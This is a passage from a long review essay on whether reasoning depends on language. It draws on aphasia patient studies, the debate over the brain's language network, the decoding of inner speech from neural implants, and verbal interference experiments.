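S.A. and the others are not typical of people with aphasia, a high proportion of whom may have substantial difficulty with numbers, according to *Evaluation of the SWAN Game‐Based Approach to Re‐Building Numeracy Skills in Aphasia*. Baldo and colleagues found a similar pattern in reasoning. They analysed the card-sorting scores of 81 people with left-hemisphere strokes. In the test, the examiner says only whether each card is in the right place, and changes the sorting rule without warning. On average, the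 46 people with aphasia completed 2.6 of the 6 sorts, and the 35 without aphasia completed 4.4. People who understood speech better also sorted better (a correlation of 0.46), so comprehension accounts for about a fifth of the variation in sorting.

They also compared two picture tests in 60 stroke patients. In one, patients put pictures in order to tell a story. In the other, which takes less reasoning, they identified what was missing from a drawing. On the story test, the 37 people with aphasia scored 35% and the others 61%. The difference was significant after adjusting for age, education, time since the stroke and the size of the damaged area. On the missing-part test, the scores were 49% and 69%, and the difference was not significant after the same adjustments.

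Baldo and colleagues take this as evidence that losing language harms reasoning in particular. The results support that claim only weakly, because the gaps on the two tests are similar (26 and 20 points). Also, by the tests' published norms, seven of the 37 people with aphasia were clearly impaired at spotting missing parts, compared with five at ordering stories. An earlier study of theirs gives better support, because people with aphasia had disproportionate trouble with matrix problems that required them to work out a relation, compared with problems they could solve by completing a visual pattern.

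Lupyan and colleagues add that people with aphasia have trouble focusing on a single property, such as the colour that cherries and bricks share. The researchers consider this ability the basis of much abstract reasoning.

Fedorenko and colleagues reply that the language areas lie next to areas that people use to reason, so a large stroke often damages both. But taking the size of the damage into account did not change Baldo and colleagues' results. People with and without aphasia also scored about the same on a test of matching faces (81% and 84%), so a general decline in mental ability doesn't explain the poor reasoning.

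This answer is incomplete because two areas of damage can be the same size but in different places. Damage that causes severe aphasia is centred on the language areas and tends to extend into nearby areas, while matching faces probably relies on areas further away. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to know where each patient's language and reasoning areas were before the stroke, and they almost never do.

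In *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy*, Duricy, Durisko and Fiez (2025) tested 104 people who had survived strokes in the left hemisphere. People with more severe aphasia did worse on tasks with exact numbers, but not at judging which of two clouds of dots was larger. Poor scores with exact numbers were associated with damage to a large area that included part of the left inferior frontal gyrus. This association disappeared when the researchers controlled for the severity of aphasia. The loss of language could have caused the trouble with numbers, or the same damage could have caused both.

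Duricy and colleagues suggest that studies like Varley's found arithmetic intact because they used demanding calculations, which people can do by following learned procedures. Simple calculations may depend more on facts stored in words, such as times tables. But two of Duricy's four measures of exact number skill used numbers that the examiner said aloud, so a person who had trouble understanding speech would do badly on them for that reason alone. Varley's patients also still knew their times tables. S.A. got all 36 answers right from the 2, 5 and 10 times tables in 115 seconds, but needed 508 seconds for the unfamiliar 13, 15 and 18 times tables. Varley and colleagues suggest that he remembered the familiar facts as digits rather than words.

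Studies of single patients and studies of groups test different claims. S.A. could not have done so well at 78 if solving matrices required language. But Baldo and colleagues mostly defend a weaker claim, that inner speech helps people keep track of information while they solve problems. One patient's excellent scores do little to refute that. The group studies fit the weaker claim, but damage to neighbouring brain areas could produce the same results.

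### What the patients still had

The studies of arithmetic, pictured events and logic list seven patients in total, but these were only four different men, because S.A. was in all three studies and P.R. in two. If S.A.'s brain was unusual before his illness, all three studies share the problem. Kean and colleagues defend the small numbers by arguing that such profound loss of language is rare, and that patients with milder aphasia might reason with whatever language areas they have left. That is a fair defence if the aim is to refute the claim that everyone needs language to reason, but four patients don't show how most people reason.

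The men may also have learned to reason differently after their injuries. S.A. had lived with aphasia for about 33 years when Kean and colleagues tested him. G.S. had only two years to adapt and did at least as well on the number rules. This makes the explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

The men had not lost all their words. Varley's three patients matched about nine in ten spoken words to the right picture and were well above chance at judging whether two words had similar meanings. S.A. could write the names of 24 out of 60 pictures. The results are therefore strong evidence that this reasoning doesn't need sentences, which is the question that matters for Carruthers. They are weaker evidence that single words play no part in it. Arithmetic is the exception, because S.A. and S.O. were very poor with number words.

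Some people with milder aphasia can still talk to themselves silently. Baldo and colleagues cite a study in which 82% of patients who mainly had trouble producing speech said they could hear in their heads the word they wanted but not say it. Silent speech is less likely to help S.A. or G.S., whose understanding of sentences was as damaged as their speech.

### Learning to reason

All four men grew up with language and lost it as adults, so their abilities cannot show whether a child could learn to reason without it. Varley and colleagues accept that number words may help children learn number concepts, and that grammar might serve as a template for other systems with similar structure.

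Some evidence about reasoning without full language comes from people who grew up deaf and without a sign language. Baldo and colleagues describe a woman they call Chelsea, whose deafness went untreated until she was 32. She then learned many English words but very little grammar, and produced sentences such as "Two boy stand the play yard play". She did well on tasks involving jigsaws, block patterns and missing parts of drawings. She solved all the matrix problems that only required completing a visual pattern, but just 20% of those that required working out a relation.

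Baldo and colleagues argue that a lack of schooling would have lowered all her scores, but schooling may well help more with abstract puzzles than with jigsaws. Her parents left school after the sixth and ninth grades and scored normally. They had both language and some schooling, though, so comparing her with them cannot separate the effects of the two.

Lupyan and colleagues report that deaf children without a conventional sign language struggle to understand what others think and to reason about space. They note that people with aphasia can usually still understand what others think, and suggest that language matters when children first learn about other minds, mainly because people tell each other what they think. Fedorenko and colleagues agree that growing up without language is harmful and delays some kinds of reasoning, but note that people who grew up this way can still learn mathematics,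 reason about relations and work out chains of causes.

Studies of young children are just as hard to interpret. Some researchers report that infants who do not yet speak can infer that if one of two possibilities is false, the other must be true. Others have found that children as old as two and a half fail at such simple inferences. Kean and colleagues note that these late failures may mean children need some language before they can reason this way, or only that their attention and self-control are still too immature for the tasks.

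## Whether words could serve thought outside the language areas

When volunteers reasoned in the scanner, their language network mostly responded little or not at all. We can conclude that they reasoned without words only if we assume that no other part of the brain represents words and sentence structure. If another part does, they could have reasoned in words while their language network stayed near its resting level.

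Fedorenko and colleagues have good reasons to look in the language network first. Because it handles both understanding and producing language in any form, it probably stores the knowledge of language that these activities share. In *Distributed Sensitivity to Syntax and Semantics throughout the Language Network*, Shain, Kean and colleagues found that sensitivity to grammar and word meaning is spread across the whole network, so measuring any part of it should pick up both. But these findings cover only the network, so they don't establish the assumption about what the rest of the brain doesn't do.

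The evidence from patients with severe aphasia supports the assumption better for sentences than for single words. If some other area could handle sentence structure by itself, S.A. and G.S. should have kept more of their ability to follow simple sentences. But Varley's three patients still understood most of the single words they heard. Either what remained of their language areas was enough for that, or other areas store words too.

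The evidence from the patients does not depend on where the brain stores grammar. S.A. could not use grammar to understand a simple sentence, but he still solved most of the matrix problems. Anyone who thinks he solved them in English sentences has to suppose that his grammar worked for thinking but not for understanding other people.

### The exchange over the language network

In *Language is widely distributed throughout the brain*, Drijvers, Small and Skipper (2025) reject the assumption outright. Their letter in Nature Reviews Neuroscience responds to a review in which Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev called the language network a natural kind, meaning a real division in the brain rather than just a convenient label. Drijvers and colleagues find it implausible that a language network cut out of the brain, kept in a vat and fed text would still understand the text.

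Fedorenko's side can agree that many brain areas contribute to understanding. In *What Does It Mean to Understand Language?*, Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2025) argue that understanding takes more than extracting the surface meaning of words, because a listener also builds a mental model of the situation. Someone who hears that the rose in the vase has wilted may picture a drooping flower and infer that nobody changed the water. The network in the vat would presumably stop at the surface meaning. The two sides disagree about whether the areas outside the network represent language or the things that language is about.

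Drijvers and colleagues also call the localizer circular, because researchers define the network by its response to language and then test in the same areas whether the response is specific to language. This would be a serious objection if both steps used the same comparison. But the reasoning studies used different tasks and separate data, and an area chosen for its response to sentences could easily have responded to arithmetic as well.

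The objection is stronger against the assumption that words are represented only in the language areas. The localizer's comparison leaves out the areas that plan speech, and averaging over many sentences can hide an area that responds to only a few words. The localizer finds areas that respond to language in general, so other areas could still represent particular words.

### Words that disappear in an average

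Skipper's group has tested the point about averaging. In *The entire brain, more or less, is at work*, Aliko, Franch and colleagues start from the idea that each word engages areas suited to its meaning and context, so the areas differ from word to word. Suppose someone hears ten words. An area in the temporal lobe raises its signal by 1% for every word, while an area that controls the hand responds only to "dig", also by 1%. Averaged over the ten words, the response is 1% in the temporal area and 0.1% in the hand area. A researcher who counts only averages above 0.5% will report the temporal area alone, although the two areas responded equally to "dig".

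Aliko and colleagues first combined 85 meta-analyses (statistical summaries of many experiments) on topics from speech sounds to syntax. The familiar frontal and temporal regions stood out in the combined results. When they compared studies of verbs with studies of nouns, the differences extended far beyond these regions. Verbs were linked more strongly to areas for movement, and nouns to areas for vision.

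They then analysed scans of 86 people watching films. Words in general activated about 5% of the brain. They also looked for activity that varied with 11 properties of a word's meaning, such as how strongly people associate it with the hand, the mouth or taste. At least one property had an effect in a further 36% of the brain, and comparisons between pairs of properties showed differences in 67%. Each property had an effect in only about 4% of the brain, and the totals are high because they combine 11 maps in the first case and dozens of comparisons in the second. The main results held up in 49 people who listened to an audiobook, so the pictures in the films were not responsible.

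Aliko and colleagues believe that the familiar language regions are hubs, areas whose activity is linked to that of many others. Most of the regions that responded to words in general were hubs when the researchers averaged over a whole film, but only a few were hubs at any one moment. Using embeddings from GPT-2, an early language model, the researchers predicted the links between hubs and outlying areas (average correlation 0.22) better than they predicted activity in the hubs (0.09) or in the outlying areas (0.07). They conclude that the links carry the linguistic representations. But contextual embeddings also capture the topic of a passage, which changes slowly, and researchers measure links over a stretch of time, so some of the advantage may come from following the topic.

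Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev replied in the same journal, and Fedorenko (2025) summarised the reply in a series of posts. Drijvers and colleagues had said that the localizer averages over tens of thousands of voxels. Fedorenko answers that each region of the network has only tens of voxels, and shows one voxel in one person that responded strongly to sentence after sentence in a set of 500. An area that responded to only a few words could not do this, so the network is unlikely to be a product of averaging. She agrees that many other parts of the brain also respond to language.

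### Meaning across the cortex

The best-known evidence for this comes from *Natural speech reveals the semantic maps that tile human cerebral cortex* (2016), by Alexander Huth and colleagues. Seven people listened to more than two hours of radio stories in an fMRI scanner. The researchers described each word by how often it occurs near 985 common words, and fitted a model that predicts each voxel's response from these frequencies. They used the model to find which kinds of meaning each voxel responded to most, such as numbers, places or social relations. Voxels with such preferences covered much of the cortex in both hemispheres, and their layout was similar from person to person.

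Fedorenko accepts this result and says her own team has found single cells outside the language network that prefer particular meanings. But she argues that voxels in the network respond only to language, even when they prefer a particular kind of meaning, while areas outside it respond to meaning from any source. On this reasoning, an area that responds to both the word "rose" and a photograph of a rose holds a concept, not a linguistic representation.

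This argument is good for areas that researchers have tested with both words and pictures. It is weaker for other areas, and Huth's volunteers heard only stories. Most of what Aliko and colleagues found in the movement and visual areas probably concerns concepts, because people use the same areas to move and to see. Aliko and colleagues reply that some of these responses begin within 50 to 150 milliseconds of the start of a word, too early to follow understanding. But the responses could also begin that early if a word brings its meaning to mind very quickly.

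Aliko and colleagues also recorded from electrodes inside the skulls of ten epilepsy patients who were following stories. They could distinguish both nouns and verbs from other words using activity in the hippocampus, the amygdala and several other areas outside the language regions, though less well than inside them. This activity may reflect grammar, but it may instead reflect meaning, because nouns in stories mostly name people and things, and verbs mostly describe events. Pairs such as "growth" and "grow", which differ in grammar but hardly in meaning, would be a better test of whether these areas carry linguistic information.

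### A test that could decide

To show that an area outside the network represents words, researchers have to separate each word from its concept, and grammatical gender is one way to do this. In Spanish, "rosa" (rose) is feminine and "clavel" (carnation) is masculine, though nothing about the flowers explains the difference. An area would represent Spanish words if it responded differently to the two genders in Spanish speakers, whether they heard or read the words, but not in people who speak only English. Synonyms such as "sofa" and "couch" could serve the same purpose in English.

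Even if areas outside the language network responded differently to "sofa" and "couch", researchers would still need to find the same activity while people solve problems that contain no sentences, and to show that disrupting it makes them worse at solving those problems. If those areas instead responded the same way to "sofa", "couch" and a picture of a sofa, Fedorenko's side would be right that they hold concepts.

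Some recent results come close to such evidence. Lee, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding lexical semantic information in temporoparietal cortices*, recorded from electrodes in the temporal and parietal lobes of 12 epilepsy patients as they named pictures. They could identify the picture's category from these recordings better than chance before the patient spoke. The activity fitted embeddings computed from language better than those computed from images, which Lee and colleagues take as a sign of a linguistic code. But image embeddings mostly capture what things look like, while text embeddings also capture what they are for and where people find them. The comparison therefore separates appearance from meaning, but doesn't show whether the meaning belongs to a word or a concept.

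The review *Brain-to-Language Decoding* describes recordings from the left fusiform cortex, on the underside of the temporal lobe. An early response there depends on how similar words are in spelling, and a later one is specific to the individual word. Yan's bilingual recordings showed that hippocampal activity differs between a Spanish word and its English translation, which one would not expect if the activity encoded only concepts. Both findings weaken the assumption, but neither comes from people who were reasoning.

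### How the brain represents silent speech

Words do occur in people's thinking when they talk silently to themselves. The introduction to *Dissociable pupil-linked arousal during overt and inner speech*, an October 2026 paper, summarizes two to three decades of brain scans showing that inner speech uses frontal and temporal areas that partly overlap with those for speaking aloud. The main motor and auditory areas are usually less active during inner speech. The best evidence on whether a silent word and a spoken one share a code comes from implants.

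Wandelt and colleagues compared neural activity in the supramarginal gyrus during silent speech, speech aloud, written words and heard words in the first of their two volunteers. More than 80% of the neurons that distinguished words during silent speech also did so when he spoke aloud, and between 71% and 79% preferred at least one of the same words in both. About 78% also distinguished written words, but only 47% distinguished heard ones. A decoder trained on his silent speech worked on speech aloud and written words but did worse on heard words. Timing may be one reason, because a written word appears all at once and a spoken one takes several hundred milliseconds.

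The overlap with reading may have arisen because the man said the words to himself as he read them, or because he pictured their spelling when he was supposed to be saying them silently. When Wandelt and colleagues asked him to try imagining the sound and picturing the spelling, they could decode four words well with either method. He found imagining the sound easier and closer to what he had been doing. Neurons in an area for touch responded when he spoke aloud but not during silent speech, so small mouth movements probably did not produce the result. The second volunteer's neurons distinguished words too weakly for the same comparisons.

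In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Erin Kunz and colleagues (2025) report on four people with paralysis who had electrodes in the motor cortex. The participants tried to say seven short words, imagined saying or hearing them, listened to them and read them silently. In three participants, activity in one part of the motor cortex distinguished the words better than chance (14%) in every condition. For one woman, a decoder identified 73% of the words she imagined saying and 98% of those she tried to say aloud. For another, it did better on words she heard (92%) than on words she tried to say (80%).

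Each word produced similar activity across conditions, and the words kept their relative positions, but the differences between them shrank during inner speech. Patterns for two words that were 10 units apart during attempted speech might be only 5 apart during inner speech. The activity also differed depending on whether the person intended to move. Even so, a decoder trained only on attempted speech identified inner speech better than chance in all three people tested.

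After some training on inner speech, a decoder could transcribe imagined sentences in real time. It got 14% to 33% of the words wrong with a vocabulary of 50 words, and 26% to 54% with 125,000. These scores may understate how well the brain represents inner speech. *Relating the Neural Representations of Vocalized, Mimed, and Imagined Speech* (2026) points out that an imagined word has no outward sign of when it begins, which makes it hard to match the recording to the word.

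A shared code in one part of the brain also does not imply a shared code throughout it. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* concludes that transfer between listening, attempted speech and inner speech depends on the group of neurons and what the person has been told to do.

### Sounds or words

These codes seem to represent mainly sound and pronunciation. In Wandelt's first volunteer, the decoder recognised meaningless words about as well as real ones. In the second, it did best on "spoon" and "swimming", but it was right less than a quarter of the time overall, so we can infer little about meaning from this. Kunz and colleagues chose seven words that share no speech sounds, so a code for sounds was enough to tell them apart. Their sentence decoder also predicts speech sounds, which a language model then turns into words. Neither study shows that the neurons distinguish "rose" the flower from "rose"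 the verb.

Cohen and Zhang (2026), in *Cortical activity increases in speech motor areas*, asked eight people to repeat simple syllables in their heads, either softly or loudly. Louder inner speech went with more activity in areas that control speech, although the syllables meant nothing. Sound also matters inside the language areas. Moro (2015), in *Inner speech*, describes recordings from patients awake during brain surgery. Activity in their frontal and temporal language areas followed the rise and fall in the sound of a sentence, whether they read it aloud or silently.

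Word forms therefore have codes outside the language network, and in its strictest form the localization assumption is false. Silently saying "rose" produces a different pattern in the motor cortex from silently saying "rosa". This is compatible with the account of Fedorenko and colleagues, who describe the areas for planning and perceiving speech as sensitive only to the surface of language and not to its meaning. To draw a conclusion from a sentence, a person has to connect the sounds to what they mean and to how they combine. But sounds alone can still be useful, since a person can keep a security code in mind by repeating it silently, whether or not it means anything.

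### Inner speech that nobody asked for

Kunz and colleagues also looked for words in the brain activity of people who had not been told to use them. One woman memorised a sequence of three arrows, such as up, right, up, and then moved a joystick in those directions. While she waited to move, decoders could identify each arrow's direction from activity in the speech area of her motor cortex. They could not do this when she had only one arrow to remember, or when she memorised a path drawn as three lines. She made similar hand movements in all three tasks, so the signal probably came from silently rehearsing the words "up, right, up".

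The researchers then told her to remember the arrows either in words or as images. The signal was stronger when she used words, and a decoder trained on her attempts to say the direction words also worked on this signal. But she recalled every sequence correctly with either method. She could therefore do the task without rehearsing words, although perfect scores cannot show whether one method was easier. A second woman showed a weaker effect, which appeared only after she began to respond.

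In another task, two participants counted shapes of a particular colour on a screen. A program trained on inner speech decoded number words from their brain activity. The decoded numbers tended to increase during each trial, even though the program predicted each one independently. The participants were evidently counting in words.

Freer thought was much harder to decode. When people recalled a favourite film quotation, for example, the program produced more words than when they tried to clear their minds, but most of its output was gibberish. Kunz and colleagues suspect that decoding may work only when people use words in a concrete way, such as to count, rehearse a list or remember lyrics. In these cases words help to keep items in order, which aids reasoning, but the recordings do not show anyone drawing an inference in words.

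### Keeping the inner voice busy

Psychologists can test whether inner speech helps with a task by preventing people from using it. In a typical verbal interference experiment, volunteers first do the main task by itself. They then do it while repeating a syllable or a word such as "the", or while shadowing a recording (repeating speech as they hear it). Finally, they do it along with a nonverbal task, such as tapping a rhythm. If they do worse only with the verbal task, the main task probably relies on inner speech.

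A nonverbal task such as tapping is essential for comparison, because doing any two things at once is hard. If volunteers score 90% on the main task alone, 80% while tapping and 65% while repeating words, only 15 of the 25 points they lose while repeating words can be due to the words. Even that may be an overestimate if repeating words takes more attention than tapping, so the two tasks should be equally demanding. Researchers also need to test people on a task they can do without words, to check that repeating words doesn't make them worse at everything.

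Carruthers relied on an experiment of this kind by Linda Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues. Adults saw someone hide an object in a rectangular room with one coloured wall, and then had to find it after losing their sense of direction. They used both the shape of the room and the coloured wall while clapping along to a rhythm, but while shadowing speech they used the shape and ignored the wall, much as Cheng's rats had ignored colours and smells.

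Kristin Ratliff and Nora Newcombe questioned this result in *Is language necessary for human spatial reorientation?* (2008). People who received clear instructions used the wall even while shadowing speech. A spatial secondary task impaired performance at least as much as the verbal one, and in a larger room neither task stopped people from using the wall. Carruthers's case loses much of its support if the difficulty came from a small room and vague instructions.

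*Thinking While Talking* describes an experiment in which 81 adults did a nonverbal task that required them to reason about someone's false belief. Shadowing a spoken dialogue made them significantly worse at the task, but tapping along to a rhythm did not. The study concluded that language plays a key role when adults reason about other minds. James Dungan and Rebecca Saxe (2012) then used verbal and nonverbal tasks that disrupted spatial memory equally, and found that people reasoned about false beliefs equally well during both.

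The effect on exact numbers has held up better. Frank, Fedorenko and colleagues (2011), in *Verbal interference suppresses exact numerical representation*, found that English speakers who had to keep talking fell back on estimating quantities and made the same kinds of errors as speakers of Pirahã, an Amazonian language without words for exact numbers. The researchers adjusted the difficulty of the second task for each person, and only a verbal task had this effect. Talking interfered mainly while people were taking in the quantity. Frank and colleagues conclude that number words help people encode, store and manipulate exact quantities, adding to nonverbal ways of representing number without replacing them.

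Johanne Nedergaard, Mikkel Wallentin and Gary Lupyan (2022), in *Verbal interference paradigms*, reviewed 101 verbal interference studies. They found good evidence that inner speech helps people remember and sort things that are easy to name, remind themselves what to do next, and do mental arithmetic. The evidence was weaker for combining information from different senses, reasoning about visual details and understanding other minds. On the whole, words seem to help most when a person has to keep in mind something that a word can label.

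*Variability and methodological choices in articulatory suppression tasks* (De Livio, Gervasi and colleagues, 2026) examined 147 studies from the past decade in which people repeated syllables or words, and found uneven methods. Some volunteers spoke aloud, while others whispered or only mouthed the sounds, so nobody could check that they were doing it. Some repeated "la" and others a three-digit number, which takes up more memory. A real word such as "Monday" may also bring its meaning to mind. Few experiments have tested how much these choices matter, so results from different laboratories are hard to compare.

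Fedorenko and colleagues object that some of the behavioural effects cannot be clearly attributed to the language network. Repeating "the" mainly occupies the mouth and the areas that plan speech, so a drop in performance might show only that people use the sound of inner speech as a memory aid. If performance doesn't drop, people could still be reasoning with words without sound, as Carruthers supposes, because repeating "the" leaves most of their vocabulary and grammar free. Shadowing a dialogue is a better test of his view, because people have to perceive and produce whole sentences.

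Psychologists also disagree about how much inner speech shares with ordinary speech. According to De Livio and colleagues, some think it stops before the brain plans mouth movements, while others think it simulates those movements. Moving the mouth might block inner speech that simulates movements but not the other kind. Some psychologists believe people use both kinds, ranging from full sentences to very condensed forms. A gardener might say only "shears" to herself and mean that she left the shears on the lawn and should fetch them before it rains, so most of the thought is not in the word.

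### People who report little or no inner speech

Some people say they rarely or never hear words in their heads. Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024), in *Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice*, call this anendophasia. They compared 46 adults who reported little inner speech with 47 who reported a lot. Those with little inner speech did worse at remembering lists of words and at judging whether the names of two things rhyme. The two groups did about equally well at switching between tasks, a skill earlier researchers had linked to silent self-reminders.

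The differences between people with and without an inner voice were in tasks that depend on the sound of words, as one would expect if the inner voice mainly keeps sounds in mind. But people who score well without an inner voice may be using another method, so their scores don't show that other people's inner speech does nothing. People may also misjudge their own inner speech, because questionnaires ask them to generalise about their minds. That is harder than reporting what is in mind when a beep sounds, as Hurlburt's volunteers did.

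A person could also use words without noticing them, which an interference experiment could test with the arrow task. If repeating "the" made it harder for people with no inner voice to remember three arrows, and tapping did not, they would presumably be using words they do not hear. If repeating "the" made the task harder for other people but not for them, the two groups would be remembering the arrows in different ways.
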